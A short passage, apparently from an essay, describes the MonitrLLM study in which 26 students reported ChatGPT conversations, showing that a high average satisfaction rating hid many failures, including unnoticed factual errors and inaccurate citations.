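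Some facts, though, are about the participants themselves. If a patient can't understand an answer, it is unclear to her, whatever a linguist thinks. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), at Brown and the University of Pennsylvania, built a browser tool that uses this kind of knowledge. For two weeks, 26 students sent in conversations with ChatGPT, along with what they had wanted, how it had gone and a satisfaction rating. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet by the students' own accounts 45 of the 194 conversations the researchers could analyse had failed in some way. The students chose which conversations to report, so this share isn't ChatGPT's normal failure rate, but it shows that a high average rating can hide many failures.

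The students were the best judges of whether they had got what they needed, but they could report only the false statements they noticed. The researchers classed just seven of the failures as factual errors and consider that a minimum. One student rated a conversation 4 out of 5 and mentioned that about 10% of it was inaccurate, including some of the citations, but a student who hadn't checked might have given it a 5.
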